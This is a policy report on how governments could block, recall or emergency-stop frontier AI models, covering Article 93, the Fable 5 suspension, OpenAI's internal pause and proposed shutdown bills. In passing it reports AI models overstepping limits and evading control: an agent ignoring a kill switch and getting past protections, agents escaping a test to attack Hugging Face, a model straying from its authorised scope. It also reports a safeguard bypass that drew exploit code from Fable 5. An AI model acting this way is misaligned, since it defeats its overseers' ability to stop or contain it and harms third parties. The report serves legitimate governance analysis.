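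Some unclassified details, such as the exact prompts that defeated a filter, would also help an attacker. These details mostly appear in the first and third answers. Lawmakers could let redactions of software flaws expire, since the danger usually passes once people have installed the fix, but keep redactions of pathogen instructions in place indefinitely.

### Redacted and confidential versions

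The usual way to protect sensitive details is to write two versions of a document, one for the public and one for the regulator. Suppose a developer finds that its model broke into four of ten well-defended test systems. The public version could give that result, the threshold, the type of safeguards, the remaining risk and the person who approved the release. The regulator's version would add the names of the systems, the methods the model used and the prompts that got past the filters. If even the regulator should not hold a detail, an independent expert could examine it at the developer's offices and check whether the summary was fair.

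SB 53 and Article 78 of the EU AI Act both protect sensitive information, but they regulate different people.

| | SB 53's redaction rule | Article 78 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | What developers may remove from published documents | What officials may do with the information they obtain |
| What it protects | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code; public and national security; investigations; classified information |
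| Who holds the full text | The developer, for five years | The authority, until it no longer needs it |
| Main safeguard | The developer must describe and justify redactions as far as its reasons for secrecy allow | Officials must request only what is strictly necessary, protect it against cyberattack and delete it afterwards |

In California, an excessive redaction may go unnoticed unless the Attorney General investigates. The EU's AI Office can catch one by comparing a developer's public summary with the Model Report. Combining the two approaches would work better for release decisions. Developers could redact the public version, as SB 53 allows, while officials would receive the full text under confidentiality duties like those in Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

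Confidential disclosure to a regulator works only if public-records law protects the regulator's copy. SB 53 exempts its confidential filings from California's public-records law, which also has an exemption for the Attorney General's investigation files. Federal agencies can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. A separate statute protects what the FTC collects through subpoenas. EU institutions must refuse access to a document if release would undermine public security. They must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest justifies it.

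None of these exemptions guarantees permanent secrecy. California's complaint against OpenAI made public an incident count that the company had given to investigators. A developer that files candidly runs that risk unless a court seals the evidence.

### What developers and transparency advocates disagree about

Developers have a serious argument against compelled explanations. By choosing the topics a company must address, the state also shapes what the company appears to admit. If a company publishes the statement "we judge the remaining risk acceptable," opponents will quote it after any accident, so lawyers will write it to survive a lawsuit rather than to inform readers. Publishing the details can also help rivals that did less work and show attackers where to look for weaknesses. If a court later finds that the state should never have demanded the information, the company cannot make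 it secret again.

Differing state rules add to these costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports. Its president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that inconsistent duties burden small businesses most and could lead some to leave a state, according to Keith. This argument is weaker for frontier safety reports, because the heaviest state duties do not apply to small companies and the three state laws are very similar.

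Transparency advocates point out that companies hold the evidence about risks the public bears. In a brief supporting AB 2013, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The Open Markets Institute warns that neither lawmakers nor the public can govern the technology properly if companies can use the First Amendment to hide basic facts about a product. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, which suggests that voluntary disclosure will not be enough.

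Striking down a disclosure law also makes the information harder to get. After *NIFLA*, a journalist at the Center for Investigative Reporting spent more than a year using contracts and tax filings to piece together how pregnancy clinics in Florida operated, according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. Reporters could not reconstruct an AI developer's decision to release a model this way, because no contract or tax filing records how much risk a chief executive accepted.

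Evidence could settle part of this dispute. xAI says that data summaries cannot help consumers and would destroy the value of its secrets. According to Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes the claim of severe harm less believable. This does not prove that more detailed disclosures would be harmless, since a summary can be too vague to reveal much. Researchers could test whether buyers choose differently after reading safety results, whether rivals copy disclosed methods, and whether attackers use published details. Bernal expects the lawsuit itself to produce better evidence on whether AB 2013's summaries are useful.

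Other parts are about values. Even with perfect evidence, a court would have to judge how much freedom a company should have to stay silent about a danger it imposes on others, and whether a mistaken disclosure is worse than a mistaken release. The two sides also differ on who should decide. Schruers wants one national approach, while Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, wants states to try different ones because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

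## Government powers to block, restrict or recall a model

A regulator that concludes from a developer's evidence that a release is unsafe still needs the legal power to overrule the developer's decision. The European Commission has had this power since August 2026. The US government has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. The UK government cannot stop a release. Of the four governments compared here, only China's requires companies to satisfy a regulator before they launch.

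| | Before release | After release | Used on a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No approval needed | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Apparently not |
| US | No approval needed; voluntary testing | Commerce Department can demand an export licence | Yes, in June 2026 |
| UK | No approval needed; voluntary testing | No power over models as such | No |
| China | Security assessment and filing for services offered to the public | Regulators can order a company to suspend a service | The filing is routine |

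### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its power to intervene took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a developer to:

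- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- add safeguards, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act expressly requires an evaluation only for the request for safeguards, so, read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model it had never tested. A developer would probably challenge such a recall in court, because EU law requires that a measure go no further than necessary. The Commission would therefore want strong evidence first, most likely from its own tests.

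Before it makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the Office found that outsiders could defeat a model's cyber filters in an hour, for example, the developer might offer to limit the risky functions to vetted customers. The Commission could make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It would then mainly need to check whether the developer had kept the commitment. Article 93 sets no time limit for the dialogue, and the model can stay on sale while it continues.

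Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for intentionally or negligently failing to comply. The Commission must hear the developer first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum is the same as for a misleading answer. For a large developer, it is 3 percent of yearly turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. Article 101 also provides no daily penalty for continued refusal, so a developer with a very profitable model might decide to pay the fine rather than comply.

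It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. The Act defines recall for AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as chatbots, but not for models, the components that produce a system's answers. Recalling a system means any measure that aims to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled for those who have it. The term "making available on the market" is clearer because, as SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows, its definition covers both systems and models, whether supplied for payment or free.

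The system definition fits a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can disable it for EU customers. It leaves unclear whether a bank that built a product on the model must recall that product too. Because the definition concerns systems that others have received, a developer might comply and still use the model internally. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made any request under Article 93 or to have had to resolve these questions.

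### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

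Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The wording of the order made this hard to avoid. A developer can block access from a country, but it cannot use location to distinguish a foreign national in California from an American there.

The Commerce Department issued the order. Just Security noted that the government did not at first publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. One provision lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it inform a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. According to Just Security, the department has often sent letters under the second provision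 to companies that export semiconductors to China.

It is doubtful that export law covers access to a hosted model. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country, but a customer of a hosted model receives only the model's answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter targeted the models and did not specify any controlled information that their answers might contain. No court appears to have ruled on the argument. Tech Jack Solutions reports that on 18 June a bipartisan group in the House asked the department to justify the order. Representative Ted Lieu later called the use of an export law awkward, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

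Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the main source for the technical reason. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

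Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

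If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used other models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its 12 June statement described only minor, already known vulnerabilities, while its 30 June account mentioned the exploit code. The government may also have had information it did not share. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted to an ordinary bypass or acted on something more serious.

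Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, because applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The argument is persuasive because Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses.

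The suspension also affected users whose governments had no say in it. In July the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, cited the US restrictions as evidence that Britain may be unable to rely on its allies for access to critical technology.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of an internal model

OpenAI has withdrawn a model from its own staff without a government order. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the company paused limited internal access to a model trained to work on long tasks after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring that follows the whole course of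 a task and gave users more control.

The decision was less disruptive than suspending Fable 5, because no customer depended on the model. It also shows that a recall power limited to products on the market would miss some dangerous models. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need monitoring and the ability to pause access or return to an earlier arrangement.

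The six questions for a decision record apply to decisions to stop a model as well as decisions to release one. The table shows what became public about each of the two withdrawals.

| Question | Fable 5 | OpenAI's internal model, from the company's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What was found? | A bypass that exposed software vulnerabilities and produced one exploit; Anthropic published this, not the government | New kinds of failure on long tasks |
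| Against which threshold? | None published | None given |
| Which safeguards? | A new classifier | New tests, training, monitoring and user controls |
| What risk remained? | No government assessment published; Anthropic reports that government testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong | No estimate given |
| What was the decision? | Suspension on 12 June, lifted on 30 June | Pause, then limited access |
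| Who decided, and on whose advice? | The Commerce Department; its advisers are unknown | No person or committee named |

Neither record gives a threshold, so nobody outside can predict which finding would lead to the next suspension.

### Vehicle recalls and defects in a model

US car safety law puts the first duty to act on the manufacturer. A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. It must describe the defect, estimate how many vehicles have it, list the main events that led to its conclusion and explain the remedy. It must then notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. If the carmaker does nothing, the agency can investigate and order a recall.

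A similar duty for AI developers would need a definition of a defect. In a 1975 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by foreseeable abuse. Including foreseeable abuse suits AI well, since developers know that people will try to trick their models. Requiring a significant number of failures is less suitable, because a trick that works on a hosted model works for everyone who learns it, whereas a worn brake endangers only the people near one car.

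Three kinds of discovery after release could reasonably count as defects: a dangerous ability that the tests missed, a reliable way past the safeguards, and a tendency to act outside instructions. Each should count if it undermines the developer's reasons for releasing the model. The EU Code already requires developers to state conditions that would invalidate those reasons, and those conditions could serve as a list of defects written in advance.

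Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. This criterion is flawed because the same bypass scores lower as rival developers release more dangerous models, even though it has become no safer. For much the same reason, the AI Office distrusts marginal-risk clauses, which excuse a risk because other models already create it.

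A notification deadline would also need a clear starting point. If the period began only when a developer concluded that its model had a defect, the developer could delay that conclusion. Starting the period when a credible report arrives would be stricter, although many reports would turn out to be trivial. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant bypasses "quickly", but its promise doesn't specify a number of days.

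Even a prompt recall comes after people have used the model, which is the main argument for requiring approval before release.

### Approval before release

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Most of the risks assessed concern content, such as subversion and discrimination, so regulators learn little from a pass about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or evade control. The rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public in China.

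In the US and the UK, government bodies test models before release if the developer agrees. In June, the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its launch. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, but this work did not lead to an official approval. Unless testing leads to an official decision, the public has no guarantee that a model is safe, and the developer can't be certain that it will stay available.

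The UK institute's access to models is uncertain too. In 2024, Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. According to Westminster Brief, the government had told Parliament by May 2026 that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. Anthropic nevertheless released a later model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving the institute access.

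The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further towards compulsory testing than any other US bill. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they take part. They would have to hand over material such as code and weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying without complying. The bill would not set a score that a model must reach before release. It has not become law, and unless it does so before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

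In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the laboratories would fund and the US government would back. Laboratories would at first volunteer models for up to 30 days of review. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. The proposals differ mainly on whether a public official or an industry-funded body should make the final decision.

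The autumn 2026 bills focus on stopping a model in an emergency. The House FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary that power, and Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request and on proof of imminent catastrophic harm. The draft would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. This would prevent a repeat of the June order, and it would leave officials unable to block a model whose danger was serious but not yet imminent.

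Requiring a model to pass safety tests before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the evidence. It would also make officials state the threshold for passing. But an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and even thorough tests miss some dangerous models. The approving body would also need expert staff. The US government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An underfunded body could delay releases or approve models without properly checking them.

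### The UK committee's proposals

Two parliamentary committees have asked the UK government to stop relying on agreement with developers. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for dedicated legislation. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks.

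The more detailed plan for frontier models is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that safety thresholds differed between developers, and that each developer judged whether its own systems met them. It also concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about safety.

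Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out what the committee wants in a bill in the next parliamentary session:

- **Model access:** developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- **Evidence before release:** developers would have to substantiate their safety claims in an assessment open to independent scrutiny, and repeat it after a material change in the system's abilities, safeguards or use.
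- **Power to stop:** a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.
- **Irreversible release:** models that nobody can take back would need stronger safeguards.

Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division addresses a criticism of the Fable 5 order, because the committee believes that companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right they have to challenge them. The division would also give the regulator authority during training, where Article 93 is weakest.

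The plan's main difficulty is jurisdiction. The committee acknowledges that companies in the US and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a hosted service out of the UK, but it would struggle to make a foreign laboratory stop a training run. It could offer market access in return for cooperation, but this would work only if the UK market were valuable enough to the developer.

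The government does not appear to have published a formal response, which by convention is due within two months. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI needed four guardrails: human control, openness from developers, oversight by independent experts, and keeping the technology from bad actors. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He presented the guardrails as aims for an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and none is a commitment to let a regulator block a release.

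### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these powers depend on somebody being able to switch the model off, and nobody can do that once the developer has published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it without contacting the developer, who often has no list of the people who have one.

Even if most people obeyed an order to delete a model, anyone who kept a copy could upload it again. If 10,000 people downloaded a model before a regulator acted and 99 percent of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain. Companies with lawyers are the most likely to comply, while criminal groups have a strong incentive to keep their copies.

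The remaining copies are also hard to find. Users compress weights to fit smaller computers, retrain them for special tasks and merge them with other models. Each change produces a different file, so a search for exact duplicates would miss the modified copies. A developer can publish a new version with better safeguards, but users don't have to install it.

Governments can take partial measures. Article 93 could stop a company from distributing a model further, even free of charge, if the supply is part of its commercial activity. Large hosting sites could remove the model's files, and cloud companies could refuse to run them. These steps would make a dangerous model less convenient to obtain and use at scale. They would matter most for attacks that need a lot of computing power, and less for a model that gives one person useful advice about a pathogen.

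Published weights also make recalls of other models less effective. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its Kimi models. The US order took Fable 5 off the market, but it could not have stopped people from using models like Kimi K2.7 to reproduce the exploit.

Before publishing weights, a developer should test a version of the model that it has trained to stop refusing harmful requests, because attackers will use such a version. It could also first offer the model as a hosted service for some months, and publish the weights only if monitoring found no serious misuse. Monitoring would not reveal what people could do after retraining the model, so the developer would still need to run the tests.

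These precautions have drawbacks. Researchers use published weights to study how models work, and hospitals can run them without sending patient records to an outside company. Publication is dangerous because it is permanent, but that permanence also protects users from sudden suspension. A British company that relied on Fable 5 lost its model on the evening of 12 June, while one that had built its product on downloaded weights would have kept working.

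## Emergency shutdown orders

No US law authorizes officials to order an emergency shutdown of a frontier model. The closest tools are Article 93 of the EU AI Act and the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, but neither sets out a procedure for stopping a model in an emergency.

Everything else is a proposal. Two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Three House members have published an outline of a third, the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic is circulating its own draft, and California's governor has released recommendations for a state law. Senate negotiators also want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

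The idea predates this year's attacks. California's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required that before training a covered model, a developer be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, and stopping the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. The requirement did not cover copies that other people controlled, which developers of published models could not have shut down. The bill gave no official a direct power to order a shutdown, but the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

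On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* told California officials to advise him on a "kill switch" for frontier models, which independent organisations would continually test. The resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. They would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reports. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December.

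### What would trigger an order

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending, so the Secretary could act before anyone is harmed. The act's definition of a catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but it adds non-public help with a cyber weapon.

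*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary on the bill, notes that a developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even a harmless one, but the Secretary could shut the model down only if the danger reached the catastrophic scale.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires an incident to have already happened, but the incident can be much smaller. A model's unintended conduct qualifies if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Three other kinds of incident qualify even if they cause no harm: sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding actions or abilities from monitoring, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. All of them must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

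The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill is a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Politico's account as relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Some press reports have described the trigger as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but serious injuries also count, and the harm need not have occurred. Politico obtained the draft, which Anthropic does not appear to have published.

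The newest federal proposal is less specific. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". California's trigger is an "emergency", and CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) criticizes both phrases as standards of judgment. Unless the law specifies what evidence meets them, officials will have to decide under pressure.

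### Whether a test result would be enough

Suppose evaluators find that a released model, with its filters on, can guide untrained people through nearly every step of making a dangerous pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, this result could justify a shutdown order before anyone attempted an attack, because people could already use the model this way. The same result from a version without filters, running on secured computers, would be much weaker evidence of imminent danger. In that case, officials would also have to show that the filters fail or that someone could steal the weights.

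The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government give emergency orders only after an incident, so a safety test result alone would not be enough. For biological weapons, that could mean waiting for ten deaths. The bill does ask regulators to consider requiring developers to be able to slow or restrict a model when there is credible evidence of risk.

A cyber test result has to show how a model could cause large-scale damage. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, but the network was weakly defended, so that result alone would probably not have met a $1 billion threshold. The case would be much stronger with proof that ordinary users could reliably get past the filters on a model able to break into well-defended infrastructure. The bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably not have met the threshold if, as Anthropic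 maintains, weaker models could do the same work.

The AI Kill Switch Act treats loss of control differently depending on where it occurs. Officials could act immediately if a model switched off its monitoring during ordinary work inside the company, but the Act excludes the same behaviour in a simulated office task. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed from its authorised scope in internal tests, so that behaviour would not trigger an order under the Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to connect the behaviour to a danger of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale.

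The exemption for testing makes it unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but they had escaped from a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so officials could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that it was still running a structured test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have considered such a case.

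A persuasion experiment would seldom justify an order under any of these proposals, because none of the definitions made public lists manipulation.

### Who gives the order, and how quickly

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of identifying it. The Secretary could also act without a referral. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to allow it.

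The attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly 60 hours. An evaluator who discovered it at the start and took the full 72 hours allowed would have reported it after it ended. During an attack, the reporting deadline matters less than whether officials can get information directly from the developer.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce officials would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order even after concluding that the risk was imminent.

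In the table, a dash marks a point that the sponsors' announcements or the press accounts leave open.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act, as announced | Anthropic's draft, as reported | California, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | Outline | Draft, not introduced | Recommendations |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Incident outside testing | Serious and immediate danger | Imminent risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | Emergency that the developer refuses to contain |
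| Would a test result alone do? | Yes, if it shows imminent danger | No | — | Yes, if it shows imminent danger | — |
| Who orders | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | — | Federal judge | State officials |
| Effective | On delivery to the developer | As soon as practicable | — | After the judge's order | Immediately |
| First challenge | Hearing, if requested within 10 days | Petition within 48 hours | — | Before the judge | — |
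| End | 45 days at most, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No fixed date | — | — | — |
| Disclosure | To Congress within 3 days; final orders published | Report to Congress; notice to users | — | — | — |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | Amount not given | — | — |

A state shutdown power might survive the FRONTIER Act. The July text would bar some new state duties, including outside audits but not shutdown orders. It also makes the Secretary's procedure the only one available, but that rule binds federal officials, including the president, and not states. California might therefore keep the power to stop a model but lose the power to require developers to have their off switches independently verified.

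### Challenging and ending an order

A developer that received a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, would have to show the developer the evidence, and would bear the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order. A final order would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

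The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order as long as the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 could therefore end before any court could review it on other grounds.

The bill would require a fuller explanation than officials gave for that suspension. An order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, any fix that would remove the danger, and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public would see final orders, their renewals and written decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but a provisional order that lapsed would not have to be published. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but would not have to disclose whether that official agreed.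 A government decision, like a developer's, could therefore leave the sixth question in a decision record unanswered.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an earlier court challenge. A developer could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force during the petition, and the bill sets no expiration date for it. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it and does not require a public version.

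### What stopping a model involves

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out a shutdown order itself, and the government would have no direct access to the developer's servers. Officials could check compliance afterwards through audits, operating data and inspections.

A developer runs thousands of copies of a popular model at once, often in several countries. To stop them, it first refuses new requests, then ends the work already under way. Agents take more care to stop because they may have started programs on other machines or obtained passwords to other systems. Those programs can keep running after the model stops, so staff have to find and stop them and cancel the passwords.

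Cloud companies may also hold copies of the weights to serve their own customers, and these copies could keep running after the developer turns off its own service. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of an order and worked with the developer to keep the model running. It would also cover altered versions and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. SB 1047 would have covered only models that the developer controlled.

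Customers need an alternative when a model is shut down. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages could move to an earlier version if the developer kept one ready, but otherwise staff would have to sort them by hand. The AI Kill Switch Act would require regulators to consider backup systems and steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing the model or disabling one function. It would also make the developer warn affected users and preserve the weights and operating records so that investigators could find out what happened.

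A written shutdown plan does not prove that a shutdown will work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch, got past several other protections and had to be stopped by hand. California recommends that developers demonstrate a shutdown in advance, which would address this risk. A useful drill would measure how long it took to stop the last copy, how many copies staff had missed, and which customers' services failed. It should include agents doing long tasks, because they are much harder to stop than an idle chatbot.

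### The halts of 2026

The developer of Fable 5 suspended the model on the day of the government's order. This showed that a closed commercial model can be stopped within hours, at least when the developer cooperates.

Companies have been more selective when halting their own work. OpenAI withdrew one model from its own staff in July, paused some of its reinforcement learning in August, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of new models. Developers can therefore stop one activity while continuing others, and an order can halt a training run without taking a finished product away from customers.

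The public accounts are less informative about speed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts is much faster than any of the proposed government procedures, but the company does not appear to have published how long its halts took from the decision until the last process stopped. It is also unclear whether the September pause has ended. A company can restart its own work without telling the public, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish a decision to lift an order.

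These cases also provide little evidence about what happens when a developer refuses to comply. Each company either chose to stop or obeyed quickly, and none had to shut down a model that was actively resisting at full scale.

### Mistakes, political misuse and delay

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is unlikely to use a kill switch in time to stop a real attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and stop competing to do better.

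The Fable 5 order makes the fear of mistakes credible if Anthropic's account of the bypass is right. Thierer's point about speed is weaker for attacks that last for days, as the one on Hugging Face did, because an order could still limit the damage if officials learned of the attack early enough.

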